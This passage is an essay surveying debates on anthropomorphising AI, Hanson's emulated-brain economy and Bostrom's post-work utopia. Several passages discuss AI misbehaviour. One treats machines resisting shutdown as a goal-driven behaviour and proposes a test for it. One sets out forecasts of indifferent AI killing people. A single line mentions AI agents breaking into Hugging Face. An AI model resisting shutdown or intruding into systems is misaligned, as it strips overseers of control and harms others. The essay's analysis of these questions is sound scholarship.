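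The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that resembling something else does not make a thing unreal. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes that they are impossible. This is a good answer if Chiang meant to refute the danger. A company that ruins a river to meet a sales target is itself a real case of a capable system pursuing a poor measure of what people want. Chiang's essay works better as a reason to discount executives' testimony. If they would find the strawberry story convincing whether or not it were true, their conviction adds little evidence for it.

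Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people project something more basic than dominance or greed onto AI. In *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026 for his newsletter AI Prospects, he objects to what he calls the "creature frame", the expectation that anything intelligent will be a single lasting individual that looks after itself. Animals are like that because each had to survive and reproduce for its line to continue. Developers select the parameters of AI models for performance on tasks, and an AI service may consist of dozens of models that start up, do a job and stop. Drexler accepts the reasoning about resources and shutdown for systems that do pursue final goals, but complains that people apply it to every sufficiently intelligent system.

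Boudry goes further in *What Does AI Want?* He thinks talk of "goals" confuses an animal's lasting drives, which belong to a self, with a program's narrow targets, which depend on the context. He says a language model nobody is using would stay idle forever. A commenter on the essay replied that AI agents already pursue goals for an hour or more and that the length of time is growing quickly. Another pointed to the incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

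Drexler also argues that pessimists have the heavier burden of proof, because they must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he needs only one design that stays safe. That would prove safe superintelligence is possible, but a single dangerous design may still make the world unsafe, since somebody could build it while everyone else uses Drexler's. His argument is therefore reassuring only to the extent that people can agree on what not to build, which Vinge thought they could not do.

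### The opposite error

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call the opposite mistake *mechanomorphism*, which they define as expecting an AI to behave like a stereotypical machine. They discuss it in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main example is Garry Kasparov, who said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him at chess, because machines lacked intuition and imagination. In 1996, an early version of Deep Blue gave up a pawn against him for a long-term advantage, and he called it a wonderful and extremely human move. He won that match but lost the 1997 rematch.

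Kasparov was right that Deep Blue lacked anything like his intuition. It found the move by searching through enormous numbers of positions. But he wrongly assumed that a player without intuition would play like a human without intuition. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that mechanomorphism is often anthropomorphism "with an extra step", because it still assumes that only the human way of thinking works.

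They apply this to arguments on their own side too. They reject the claim that AIs will take revenge for unpaid work, since nobody has shown that a machine would have the feelings behind revenge. They also reject the story of a machine that wipes out humanity without realising that people would object. A machine that was good at predicting the world would know what people wanted, but they fear it would not care. This also answers the claim in Chiang's essay that the strawberry-picker lacks insight into what it is doing.

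The original paperclip story can also be accused of mechanomorphism, because a tireless machine with one fixed aim is close to the stereotype of a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares now expect a stranger AI, whose training leaves it with aims that nobody asked for. They think it would probably be indifferent to people and might kill them as a side effect. Rejecting the human and machine stereotypes does not establish this forecast, which still needs the reasoning about resources and some evidence that the unwanted aims would be strong and open-ended enough to outweigh everything else.

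### Inflated humans and the word "superhuman"

A comparison can also go wrong because of a mistake about people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word *anthropofabulation* for the habit of judging other minds by an exaggerated picture of human ones. He applied it first to animal research and later to AI. In animal research, a sceptic might deny that chimpanzees understand one another because they fall short of a demanding standard, without checking how often people meet it.

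A program that often gives false explanations for its choices may still be reasoning, since people give false explanations too. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were in fact identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, yet nobody mentioned its position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. If false explanations rule out reasoning, those shoppers were not reasoning either. It might still be true that the program doesn't reason, but showing this would take a different test.

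Anthropofabulation can lead people to overestimate machines as well as underestimate them. The perfectly consistent agent in Tarsney's model always chooses whatever best serves a fixed set of preferences. It comes from a theory that economists and mathematicians developed largely as an idealised account of human choice, and real people fit it badly. Anyone who assumes that greater intelligence must bring a mind closer to this ideal may be extrapolating from an inaccurate picture of humans.

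The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to the word "superhuman" for nearly the opposite reason. She thinks it reflects too narrow a view of people. She points out that nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for outrunning a sprinter, and argues that Superman deserves the word because he also loves, grieves and doubts more intensely than other people. In 2023, she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a machine without empathy or self-reflection could be superhuman merely by solving problems faster. He asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. Vallor also notes that OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence by performance at "economically valuable work", which excludes activities such as playing with one's children.

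Vallor's point about language is sound. An author who slides from "better than people at most tasks" to "better than people" has assumed that a person is a collection of tasks. It doesn't follow that the machines are less dangerous, since a machine doesn't need to feel grief to outplan the people trying to stop it, and Vallor agrees that powerful AI needs much better control. She is also more certain than the evidence allows when she says that an AI tool is "dark inside", since there is no agreed test for consciousness. The writer Venkatesh Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, has a similar complaint about the prefix "super", which he thinks people attach to human traits they cannot define. He jokes that a printed bus schedule thinks a thousand moves ahead. But a schedule cannot respond when a road closes, and a machine that can is worth worrying about even without a definition of superintelligence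 that Rao would accept.

### Telling a good analogy from a bad one

Almost nobody in these disputes avoids comparing machines with people, and there is no need to. Humans are the best-studied example of general intelligence. A comparison is justified when there is reason to think that whatever produces a trait in people, or something else with the same effect, is also at work in the other mind. Four questions help to decide this:

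1. What causes the trait in humans?
2. Does the same cause operate in the other mind?
3. If it doesn't, could a different cause produce the same behaviour?
4. In what situation would the two causes lead to different behaviour, and what happens there?

Without further evidence, the prediction that a machine will resent working without pay fails at the third question. People resent exploitation because they evolved among others who could cheat them, and because they learn what counts as fair. A machine has no such evolutionary history. Drexler points out that it could learn to write resentful sentences from human examples, but that would be imitation, and developers might be able to train it away.

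The claim that a machine will resist shutdown withstands the charge of anthropomorphism better. People fear death because ancestors who didn't fear it left fewer children. Machines have no such ancestry, but Omohundro's reasoning gives another cause for resistance, provided that the machine has a lasting goal. The two causes predict different behaviour. If an identical copy were about to take over its work, a machine that feared death would still object to being switched off, while one that cared only about finishing the work should allow it. Bostrom likewise expected that software able to copy itself might put little value on any particular copy. Researchers could set up that situation to test whether a machine objects.

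The questions apply equally to someone who denies that a machine could have a trait. Kasparov knew what produced inspired moves in himself and saw correctly that Deep Blue lacked it, but he did not ask whether anything else could produce such moves.

The comparison with humans is strongest for an *emulation*, a computer model of a particular person's brain detailed enough to behave as that person would. An emulation would have that person's motives because it copies the brain structure that produces them. Bostrom counted such inheritance among the main ways to predict what an artificial mind would want, but he warned that the copying, or later improvements to the copy, could easily corrupt its values.

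## Hanson's economy of emulated human brains

An emulation would have a particular person's motives, so an author writing about emulations can use what social scientists already know about people. Robin Hanson, who complained in 1998 that Vinge's singularity was too vague to debate, later used this approach to build a detailed scenario in *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016). He supposes that cheap emulations, or *ems*, arrive within perhaps a century and take over most jobs, then applies standard findings from economics, psychology and other fields to their work, cities, friendships and religion. Fitch notes in an interview with Hanson, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that Hanson's book puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand.

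Hanson assumes that emulation works, and that anyone with suitable hardware can copy an em and run it faster or slower. He also assumes that brains remain poorly understood, so nobody can redesign ems beyond a limited set of tweaks, and that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. He leaves open whether an em would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original.

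### How wages fall to the cost of hardware

Suppose an em costs 1,000 a year to run and employers pay 100,000 a year for its work. Another copy would earn 99,000 a year more than it costs, so somebody makes one. As copies multiply, employers fill their most valuable jobs and offer less for the next worker. Copying is still profitable at a wage of 50,000 or 5,000, and it stops only when the wage gets close to 1,000.

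The number of copies depends on how quickly extra workers push the wage down. If ten times as many workers each earn a tenth as much, a million workers earning 100,000 each become 100 million earning 1,000. If the wage falls only with the square root of the number of workers, it takes 10 billion workers to bring it down to 1,000. In both cases, the cost of the hardware determines the final wage. Employers would offer humans in the same jobs that wage too, and humans could not live on it.

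Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware, or at most about 4,000 in the example, once 1,000 different people have become ems and 1,000 useful tweaks exist. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of Hanson's book, Bayesian Investor asks whether wages would be 50% or 1% above subsistence, and thinks Hanson hints at 50%. The difference matters a great deal to ems, since one earning 1,500 has 500 left after paying for hardware and one earning 1,010 has only 10. But even very poor ems need not go hungry or fall ill, and Hanson expects them to spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings.

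The same reasoning explains why a few people would supply most of the copies. The best human lawyer can take only so many cases, which leaves work for other lawyers, but an em lawyer could be copied to take more. Suppose Ann's copies do 10% more work than Bob's on the same hardware. Competition among Ann's copies can push the pay for a year of Bob's work down to about 909 (1,000 ÷ 1.1). At that rate, Ann's copies break even and Bob's lose money. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a *clan*, and expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most wages. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans.

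### A thousand years in one

A typical em in the book runs at 1,000 times human speed, so a year of its life takes less than nine hours. The economy doubles every month, which would make it 4,096 times as large after a year. The em era lasts a year or two, but a typical em would experience that as one or two thousand years. A month would feel like about 83 years, so the economy would seem to grow by only 0.8% a year.

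Caplan's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* quotes the book's two arguments for such fast growth. One starts from a 3D printer that can make about half its own parts in three days. If the other half took as long, the printer could copy itself in a week, and if that half took ten times as long, the printer would need five weeks. The other is that the economy grew far faster after the change from foraging to farming, and again after the change to industry. A third jump of similar size would give a doubling time between a week and a month.

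Bryan Caplan, Hanson's fellow economist at George Mason University, finds both arguments astoundingly weak. He expects zoning laws, scarce materials and hundreds of other bottlenecks to slow growth, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the present rate. Hanson replies that a sceptic could have said the same before farming or industry. But two earlier jumps are very few to extrapolate from, and a factory that makes advanced computer chips is much harder to copy than a printer. Caplan's figure also seems too low for a world in which factories can make workers. The wage argument holds whoever is right about growth, because it requires only that copies multiply faster than well-paid jobs.

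### Where the scenario needs human motives

Some of Hanson's steps rely on competition alone, and others need people or ems to want particular things:

| Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| People agree to a scan that destroys the brain | Motives of a few volunteers |
| Ems make copies to fill vacancies | Motives of a few willing ems |
| Wages fall close to the cost of hardware | Competition, if nobody restricts copying |
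| The most productive clans take most jobs | Competition |
| Ems accept short lives and long hours | Motives, which employers can select for |
| Ems marry, worship and value hierarchy | Motives that ems keep from their originals |
| Humans keep their property | Motives and shared institutions |

The wage argument assumes very little about typical people. In a passage from his book that Econlib quotes, Hanson assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing. If 999 ems in 1,000 refuse to work for 1,500 a year, copies of the remaining one can fill every vacancy. One willing worker could not, however, undo a law that limits copying. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could prevent the fall in wages, but thinks it would need surveillance that is hard to manage. His scenario, like Vinge's, therefore assumes that people will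 fail to restrain one another.

His picture of daily life depends on many more psychological assumptions. Hanson expects ems to work perhaps twelve hours a day, and to be married, religious and conscientious because productive people today tend to be. Since they are poor, he expects them to share the values of farming societies, such as honour, order and respect for rank. Most of their work is done by *spurs*, copies that an em makes at the start of a working day and that retire or end by the end of it. Hanson thinks ems would see a spur's end as something they choose not to remember rather than a death.

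Hanson holds human nature fixed, but the people in his scenario aren't typical humans. A thousand originals out of eight billion people is one in eight million. Employers who can be that selective might find somebody with almost any combination of traits, so most people are a poor guide to what most ems would be like.

### Caplan's docile workers

Caplan makes this objection forcefully. He asks why employers would not copy the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics who serve without complaint. In a later post, Caplan set out his reasoning in five steps:

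1. Most people would not see ems as human, and the law would follow them.
2. Humans would at first control which brains they copied and what happened to the copies, so slavery would be an available option.
3. Morals and law aside, an owner's only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that he doesn't know how much they can do.
4. Copying removes this ignorance. An owner can make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, and then demand the same output from every other copy on pain of torture.
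5. Owners would breed ems for docility, like farm animals, so there would be little danger of an organised revolt.

Hanson concludes that most ems would effectively be slaves with little human personality. Since he doubts that ems would be conscious, he thinks this would be a great outcome for humanity.

Hanson, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, answers that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical labour. He argues that the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, and nobody motivates them by torture. Caplan, in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, points out that these people can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not, and they built a bomb quickly while fearing for their lives. This is a fair criticism of Hanson's evidence, but the bomb is a poor test of whether terror works, because the Soviet scientists also had stolen American designs and great privileges.

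Hanson adds in *Caplan Debate Status* that the earliest scans would destroy the brain, so the first people to become ems would either expect good treatment or die against their will. This gives the first volunteers some bargaining power, but it protects later copies only if somebody enforces the bargain. Peter McCluskey, in a comment on Caplan's post, raises the more practical difficulty that ems would work too fast for humans to supervise. An owner who checked once a day on an em running at 1,000 times human speed would have 2.7 years of work to review. The owner would have to leave discipline to em managers, who might sympathise with the workers.

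Hanson also argues that low wages leave little profit in owning slaves. If a copy costs 1,000 a year to run and a free em would do the job for 1,010, owning the copy is worth at most 10 a year. But if enslaved copies did even 10% more work, free ems would lose their jobs to them, just as Bob lost his to Ann. So the dispute is about which workers produce most. Hanson says he found no study suggesting that robot-like workers or tortured slaves are best at modern jobs, and Caplan has not cited one. Hanson's review of the research on slavery was hasty in places, however, and Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objects that some of its statements are simply wrong.

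Caplan had estimated that at least 90% of the book's details were wrong if ems were docile slaves. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and in *Hanson's Predictions* Caplan lowered the figure to 80%. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 19 clear verdicts, of which 12 (63%) were disagreements. Six of the 12 depended on ems being robot-like, and without those the figure was about 31%. The percentages suggest that much of the book's economics would hold if Caplan were right about docility, but most of its account of personality and social life would not. They record one critic's opinions, however, so they cannot show whether the book is accurate.

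Caplan thinks ems that kept ordinary human personalities would endanger the humans, who would own most of the wealth and contribute no work. He supposes that each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and puts the risk at about 40% per human year, which requires about 100 generations a year. Hanson's typical em speed would give only 40 generations of 25 years each, and a risk of 18% (1 − 0.995⁴⁰). This is still alarming, though the 0.5% is only a guess. Hanson says he offered only "a reasonable hope" that ems would treat humans as people now treat the retired.

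### Whether ems would stay human

Rafal Smigrodzki doubted that ems would stay like the humans they were copied from. In a comment that Hanson reproduces in *Social Science Critics*, Smigrodzki imagines having detailed knowledge of his own mind, tools to change it and millions of copies on which to test the changes. If ems changed themselves this way, much of the research on humans would no longer describe them. Hanson replies that the brain is a huge, tangled system that evolution did not make easy to redesign. He adds that economists already get useful results from models full of selfish agents who never forget anything or make mistakes, so their theories should also work for slightly odd ems.

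This reply works better for the wage argument than for the predictions about marriage and religion, which depend on details that Smigrodzki expects to change. People also don't need to understand a system fully to alter it. Farmers bred tame animals without knowing genetics, and doctors prescribed antidepressants before anyone knew how they worked. Ems could try changes on copies and keep the ones that helped, and they would have one or two thousand subjective years to do this. Hanson may be right that no complete redesign would succeed, but a long series of small changes could still remove the wish for a family or for rest.

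The computer scientist Lance Fortnow made nearly the opposite complaint, that Hanson's ems are more rational than people. If they are copies of humans, they may not want short lives and long retirements. An em might agree to make ten spurs that will end at five o'clock, but each spur might feel differently shortly before then. Employers could avoid this by copying people who don't mind. But the more they select for such unusual attitudes, the less Hanson can rely on studies of ordinary people.

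The political scientist Henry Farrell questions whether competition selects for efficient arrangements. He thinks firms in real markets become alike at least as much because of politics and a preference for their own kind as because they find out what works. Competition may lead to new arrangements, but haltingly and in unexpected ways. Farrell prefers the fiction of Hannu Rajaniemi, in which the owners of emulated minds reshape and break them to build vast hierarchies of exploitation.

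Farrell's doubt leaves Hanson's expectation that ems would adopt more efficient laws and forms of government much weaker than his argument about wages. An employer can give two copies the same task and see which finishes first, so competition among workers could be very effective. Legal systems are harder to compare, and a bad one may survive because its rulers benefit from it.

### Copies that act as one organism

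Hanson expects ems to trust their own clans more than people trust their families or identical twins. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) had already gone further, arguing that evolutionary pressures would favour *superorganisms*, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He compared such groups to social insects in the abstract of a seminar he gave the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. Most worker ants leave no offspring, but their work can help their colony flourish. Similarly, a copy that gives up its life may help a thousand others with the same memories and aims.

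Each member of such a group could have an ordinary human mind even if the group behaved in ways no human group ever has. Shulman thought that superorganisms could make human values more likely to lose out, but could also help solve problems of global coordination.

Clans could also undermine the argument for low wages. Suppose a single clan supplied all the workers in a profession where ten times as many workers each earn a tenth as much. Total pay would stay at 100 billion however many copies the clan made. With 100 million copies, hardware would cost the full 100 billion, but with one million the clan would keep 99 billion. It would have a strong incentive to make fewer copies, unless another clan could do the work nearly as well. Hanson's forecast of low wages therefore depends on competition between clans, and a thousand clans could find it easier to form a cartel than billions of unrelated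 workers would.

### The state of brain emulation

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulating brains. It distinguishes a *simulation*, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an *emulation*, which has to produce them by the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory not in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory or report that the memory was missing.

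To emulate a brain, researchers have to map its wiring, record its activity and build a model that fits both. Mapping has advanced furthest. The first complete map, of a tiny worm, cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on young zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron. At the zebrafish price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that new methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. At the same cost per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far.

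Recording is much harder. Nobody has recorded every electrical spike from over 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Researchers also disagree about which biological details an emulation needs. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, but it estimated the connections from a coarse MRI scan. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so Hanson's typical em would run 120,000 times as fast as the model.

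In March 2026, the head of the start-up Eon Systems said, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." His company had connected an existing model of about 140,000 fly neurons to a virtual body, which walked, groomed itself and ate. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that the body's software already included these behaviors, and the brain model only selected between them. A short script could have produced a similar video. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Hanson, an adviser to Eon, reposted another adviser's criticism of the claim.

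Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges that the model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger and arousal. These omissions matter for Hanson's scenario because an em that lacked these features would not have its original's motives. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault adds that a wiring map does not give the exact strength of each connection. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. Asimov Press thinks a human emulation is likely within the next few decades, which would still fit Hanson's timeline of a century.

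### Minds built without brain scans

Hanson's assumption about other kinds of AI has proved much less accurate. He expected the em economy to double many times before other software reached human level. By late 2026, AI built without brain scans was proving famous theorems, while emulation researchers were still working on fly brains.

The wage argument also applies to machines that are not ems. If any machine does a person's job for 1,000 a year and its owners can copy it freely, pay for that job should fall towards 1,000. But the rest of the book depends on the workers having human minds. There is no reason to expect machines without them to marry, go to church or respect the property of retired humans because they hope to retire too.

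For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about *digital minds*, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent put the chance that such minds are possible at 90%, and the chance that they will exist by 2050 at 50%. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience, but they expected the first digital minds to come from machine learning. They gave a median probability of 27.5% that digital minds would arrive before artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that matches or outperforms people at almost all economically valuable tasks.

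Respondents also expected very fast growth. Their median estimate, assuming that the first digital mind comes from machine learning by 2040, was that digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years. Some of the reasons resemble Hanson's, such as cheap copying and demand for useful workers. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already thought the subject important. The survey also doesn't directly test Hanson's forecast, because an em could do a job without being conscious.

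Respondents who expected general AI first argued, among other reasons, that emulations could come first only if developers agreed to halt work on machine learning. In Hanson's scenario, governments and companies cannot coordinate well enough to limit the copying of ems. But for ems to come first now, the same governments and companies would probably have to hold back an equally profitable technology for decades.

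## Bostrom's utopia, where work is unnecessary and human nature can be redesigned

In Hanson's scenario, competition keeps ems at work for most of their waking lives. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considered the opposite case, in which machines do everything and nobody has to work. His scenario is too remote to check, but the economist John Maynard Keynes made a milder forecast of the same kind in 1930, and the century he allowed for it is nearly over.

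### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He expected this to more or less end the struggle for subsistence, provided there were no important wars and no great growth in population. He thought people would still want some work, because nature had bred the habit into them, but that three hours a day would satisfy most of them.

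The income forecast has done well, despite an enormous war and a fourfold increase in the world's population. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, found that British income per person in 2011 was already a little over five times its 1931 level. But working hours have fallen much less than forecast. Averaged over the year, British men did about 48 hours of paid work a week in 1931 and 35 in 2011, and the decline had slowed.

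Keynes's prediction of more leisure looks better when measured over a whole lifetime. By Crafts's estimate, a 20-year-old man in 2011 could expect about 268,000 waking hours outside paid work, 58% more than in 1931. Most of the gain comes in retirement, though, and retirement grew longer mainly because people live longer. Crafts adds that a long retirement is expensive, which gives people a reason to work long hours before it.

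Keynes had anticipated the objection that people always want more. He separated *absolute* needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from *relative* needs, which they feel only if satisfying them puts them above their neighbours. He conceded that relative needs might be insatiable, but wrote as if they would keep only a minority at work. Bostrom thinks much of the extra income went on relative needs. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he gives the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. Economic growth cannot satisfy both. Similarly, if everyone's income doubles in a town with one desirable street, house prices on that street may double too, and families have to work as much as before to buy there.

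Other explanations don't involve rivalry. Higher pay lets people afford more time off, but it also raises the cost of taking it. Someone whose pay rises from 10 to 50 an hour gives up 200 for a free four-hour afternoon instead of 40. Keynes seems to have assumed that this rising cost would have only a weak effect. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames inequality for the lack of extra free time, because the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s. But inequality cannot fully explain it, since the people who did well did not take their gains as free time either. Crafts reports that by the 2010s highly educated British men were doing slightly more paid work each day than men with little education, a reversal of the old pattern.

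Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, put more weight on institutions. Using surveys from 160 countries, they found no evidence that people aged 20 to 59 work less as their country gets richer. In the United States, this group, including those without jobs, averaged about 30 hours a week in 1900 and works almost the same amount now. Men's hours fell while women's paid hours rose. The young and the old do work less in rich countries, which Gethin and Saez attribute to schools and pensions.

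These results seem to conflict with WID.world's *Past and future trajectories for labour hours, productivity, gender inequality* (2025), which reports that global working hours have fallen by 34% since 1800 and that people took 35–40% of the rise in productivity as shorter hours. Much of the difference probably arises because the WID.world figures appear to describe people in work, while Gethin and Saez average over everyone of prime working age. Both groups of researchers attribute much of the fall in hours to politics, one group citing labour laws and the other trade unions.

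The economist Richard Freeman, cited in The Irish Times (2025), notes that income per person is 30–40% higher in the United States than in France and Germany, but that American workers typically work 30% more hours. Output per hour must therefore be fairly similar. People with much the same technology have settled on very different amounts of work, so a forecaster could not have predicted their hours by knowing only how rich they would become and what "the ordinary man" was like.

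### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom's scenario avoids Keynes's mistake because it does not require people to stop wanting things. A billionaire may still want a bigger yacht, but if machines do every job better and more cheaply than people, he can't get one by working. People stop working because nobody will pay them to, so they would need another source of income, such as returns on capital or a citizen's dividend.

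Bostrom assumes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well, and asks what would be left for them to do. He calls the loss of paid work *shallow redundancy*, and considers it a relatively superficial problem, according to Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*. Schools could prepare children for leisure instead of jobs, and people could fill their lives with art, sport, conversation and nature. Keynes also hoped people would cultivate "the art of life", but he was gloomier about the transition. He feared a general nervous breakdown, and thought most of the idle rich of his day had failed disastrously at living without work.

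*Deep redundancy* extends to leisure as well. Hammerton mentions Bostrom's examples of tiny machines that exercise your body while you sleep and brain editing that gives you a new skill without study. You could still go running or study Greek, but you would not need to in order to get fit or read Homer. Even parenting might become redundant. Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, quotes Bostrom's suggestion that parents who insisted on raising their child themselves might be slightly harming the child.

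Bostrom uses the term *post-instrumental condition* for a world in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. He compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together. Having to earn the rent and brush your teeth gives your day structure, and he wonders whether people without such demands would become contented "pleasure blobs".

The technology would also make the world what Bostrom calls *plastic*, meaning that its inhabitants could arrange almost anything as they like, including their own bodies and minds. Part of this power is *autopotency*, the ability to modify one's own mental states. The scenario therefore lets people redesign human nature, and objections like Sandel's to the wish for mastery apply to it in full.

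The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, doubts that the world would stay plastic for long. Some things, such as first place in a contest and control over other people, remain scarce however good the technology is. Resources would also run short if any lineage of people or machines kept multiplying. If a population doubled every century and spread outwards at nearly the speed of light, then between year 100 and year 10,000 the volume within its reach would grow by a factor of a million (100³), while the population would grow by a factor of about 6 × 10²⁹ (2⁹⁹). The inhabitants would soon be competing for space, and so would have plenty to strive for.

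This calculation shows that unlimited reproduction cannot last, but not that it would happen. A world government could prevent it, and Bostrom thinks the arrival of advanced AI might produce one. Schwitzgebel guesses that a world without reproductive competition would be unstable, because a single lineage that broke the limits on reproduction could restart the competition. Bostrom's utopia thus depends on a degree of lasting restraint that Vinge and Hanson thought people could not achieve.

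### Why boredom is easier to remove than boringness

An autopotent person never has to be bored, because boredom is a state of mind that she can switch off. The writer Calum Chace recounts Bostrom's example of Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer has rewired his brain to take great joy in carving perfect chair legs, and he still does after making hundreds of thousands of them. His life is boring even though he doesn't feel bored, because he has changed his response to chair legs without making them more interesting.

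Bostrom thinks redesigning ourselves may not give us purpose, for a similar reason. On one common view, you have a purpose only if something worthwhile depends on your effort. You could give yourself an overwhelming feeling of purpose, but that would not make anyone need your help. This argument works only if purpose depends partly on the world outside your head, because if purpose were just a feeling, the redesign would supply it.

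Bostrom offers what he calls five rings of defence against an empty life. The innermost is pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily. The second is *experience texture*, which means taking pleasure in something worth attending to, such as beauty or truth. The third is activity valued for its own sake, and the fourth, *artificial purpose*, gives that activity a goal. A golfer's goal, for example, is to get a ball into eighteen holes using a club, so a machine that dropped the ball into the hole would not help her. People in utopia could likewise set themselves goals that rule out technological shortcuts.

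The outermost ring is *sociocultural entanglement*, which Bostrom thinks could supply natural purposes as well as invented ones. If you care about a friend, and she wants you to do something yourself, no machine can do it for you. Nor can a machine take your place in a tradition that requires its followers to take part. In Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, he suggests that even a robot indistinguishable from a child's parent would not be as good in every respect, because it would not continue the relationship the child already had.

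Relationships are the most convincing item on the list, but autopotency threatens them too. Suppose a grandmother wants her grandson to visit. In a plastic world, she could delete the wish so that her happiness no longer depended on him. Most people would still think it cold of him to suggest this. If they are right, people value such wishes enough to keep them even when they could remove them, and the grandson has a real reason to visit. But he has that reason only as long as people choose to keep needing one another.

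### Objections from Alexander and Hammerton

In *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, Scott Alexander sees the difficulty as avoiding "cheating". Utopians could give themselves endless bliss and an intense sense of meaning, but some people would consider these feelings unearned. Bostrom therefore needs activities that meet increasingly strict standards. Alexander finds some of these gimmicky. In one example, a person promises to be sad unless somebody else climbs Everest, so that the climber has someone to help.

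He also doubts that sport and religion would survive. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict exactly how much every weightlifter would lift next year, and the winner would be whoever missed the fewest training sessions. People in artificial bodies would compete mainly over who had the best body. Religion might not survive either if superhuman intelligence could establish which faith, if any, was true, because going to church could then feel like a routine duty.

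The objection to sport is stronger for champions than for everyone else. Tens of thousands of people run the London Marathon each year knowing that they will not win, and a computer that predicted their times would not remove most of their reasons for running, though it might spoil the race for spectators. Alexander's best point may be that Bostrom's book includes several short stories but none set in utopia. If an inventive author can't describe a day there that readers recognise as both happy and meaningful, the general arguments are hard to trust. But readers' failure to be moved is weak evidence, because a medieval peasant might also have been baffled by a story about modern office workers.

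Alexander prefers an idea Bostrom mentions only briefly: zones where utopia is suspended and a climber who falls really dies. This would restore danger, but someone would have to decide what to do when a dying climber changes his mind and asks to be saved. If rescue is always possible, the danger is not quite real. If rescue can be refused, utopia includes people who beg for help and don't get it.

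Hammerton's criticism is more philosophical. According to Thaddeus Metz, a leading theorist of meaning in life, a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. People whose efforts are all redundant cannot meet this condition. Bostrom replies with his own theory, on which loving and appreciating what is good can be enough. Hammerton thinks Bostrom shows that a plausible theory allows for meaning in utopia, but doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals. Nor does Bostrom explain how to weigh pleasure against meaning, so we can't tell whether extra pleasure makes up for lost purpose.

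### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick had raised part of this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes in your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people would have good reason not to plug in for life, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they do. If so, pleasure is not the only thing they value.

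Nozick also described two less famous machines that come closer to Bostrom's scenario. A transformation machine would turn you into whatever sort of person you wanted to be, and a result machine would produce any effect on the world that you could have produced. Together they resemble autopotency and a helpful superintelligence. Nozick still found them disturbing because they would live our lives for us.

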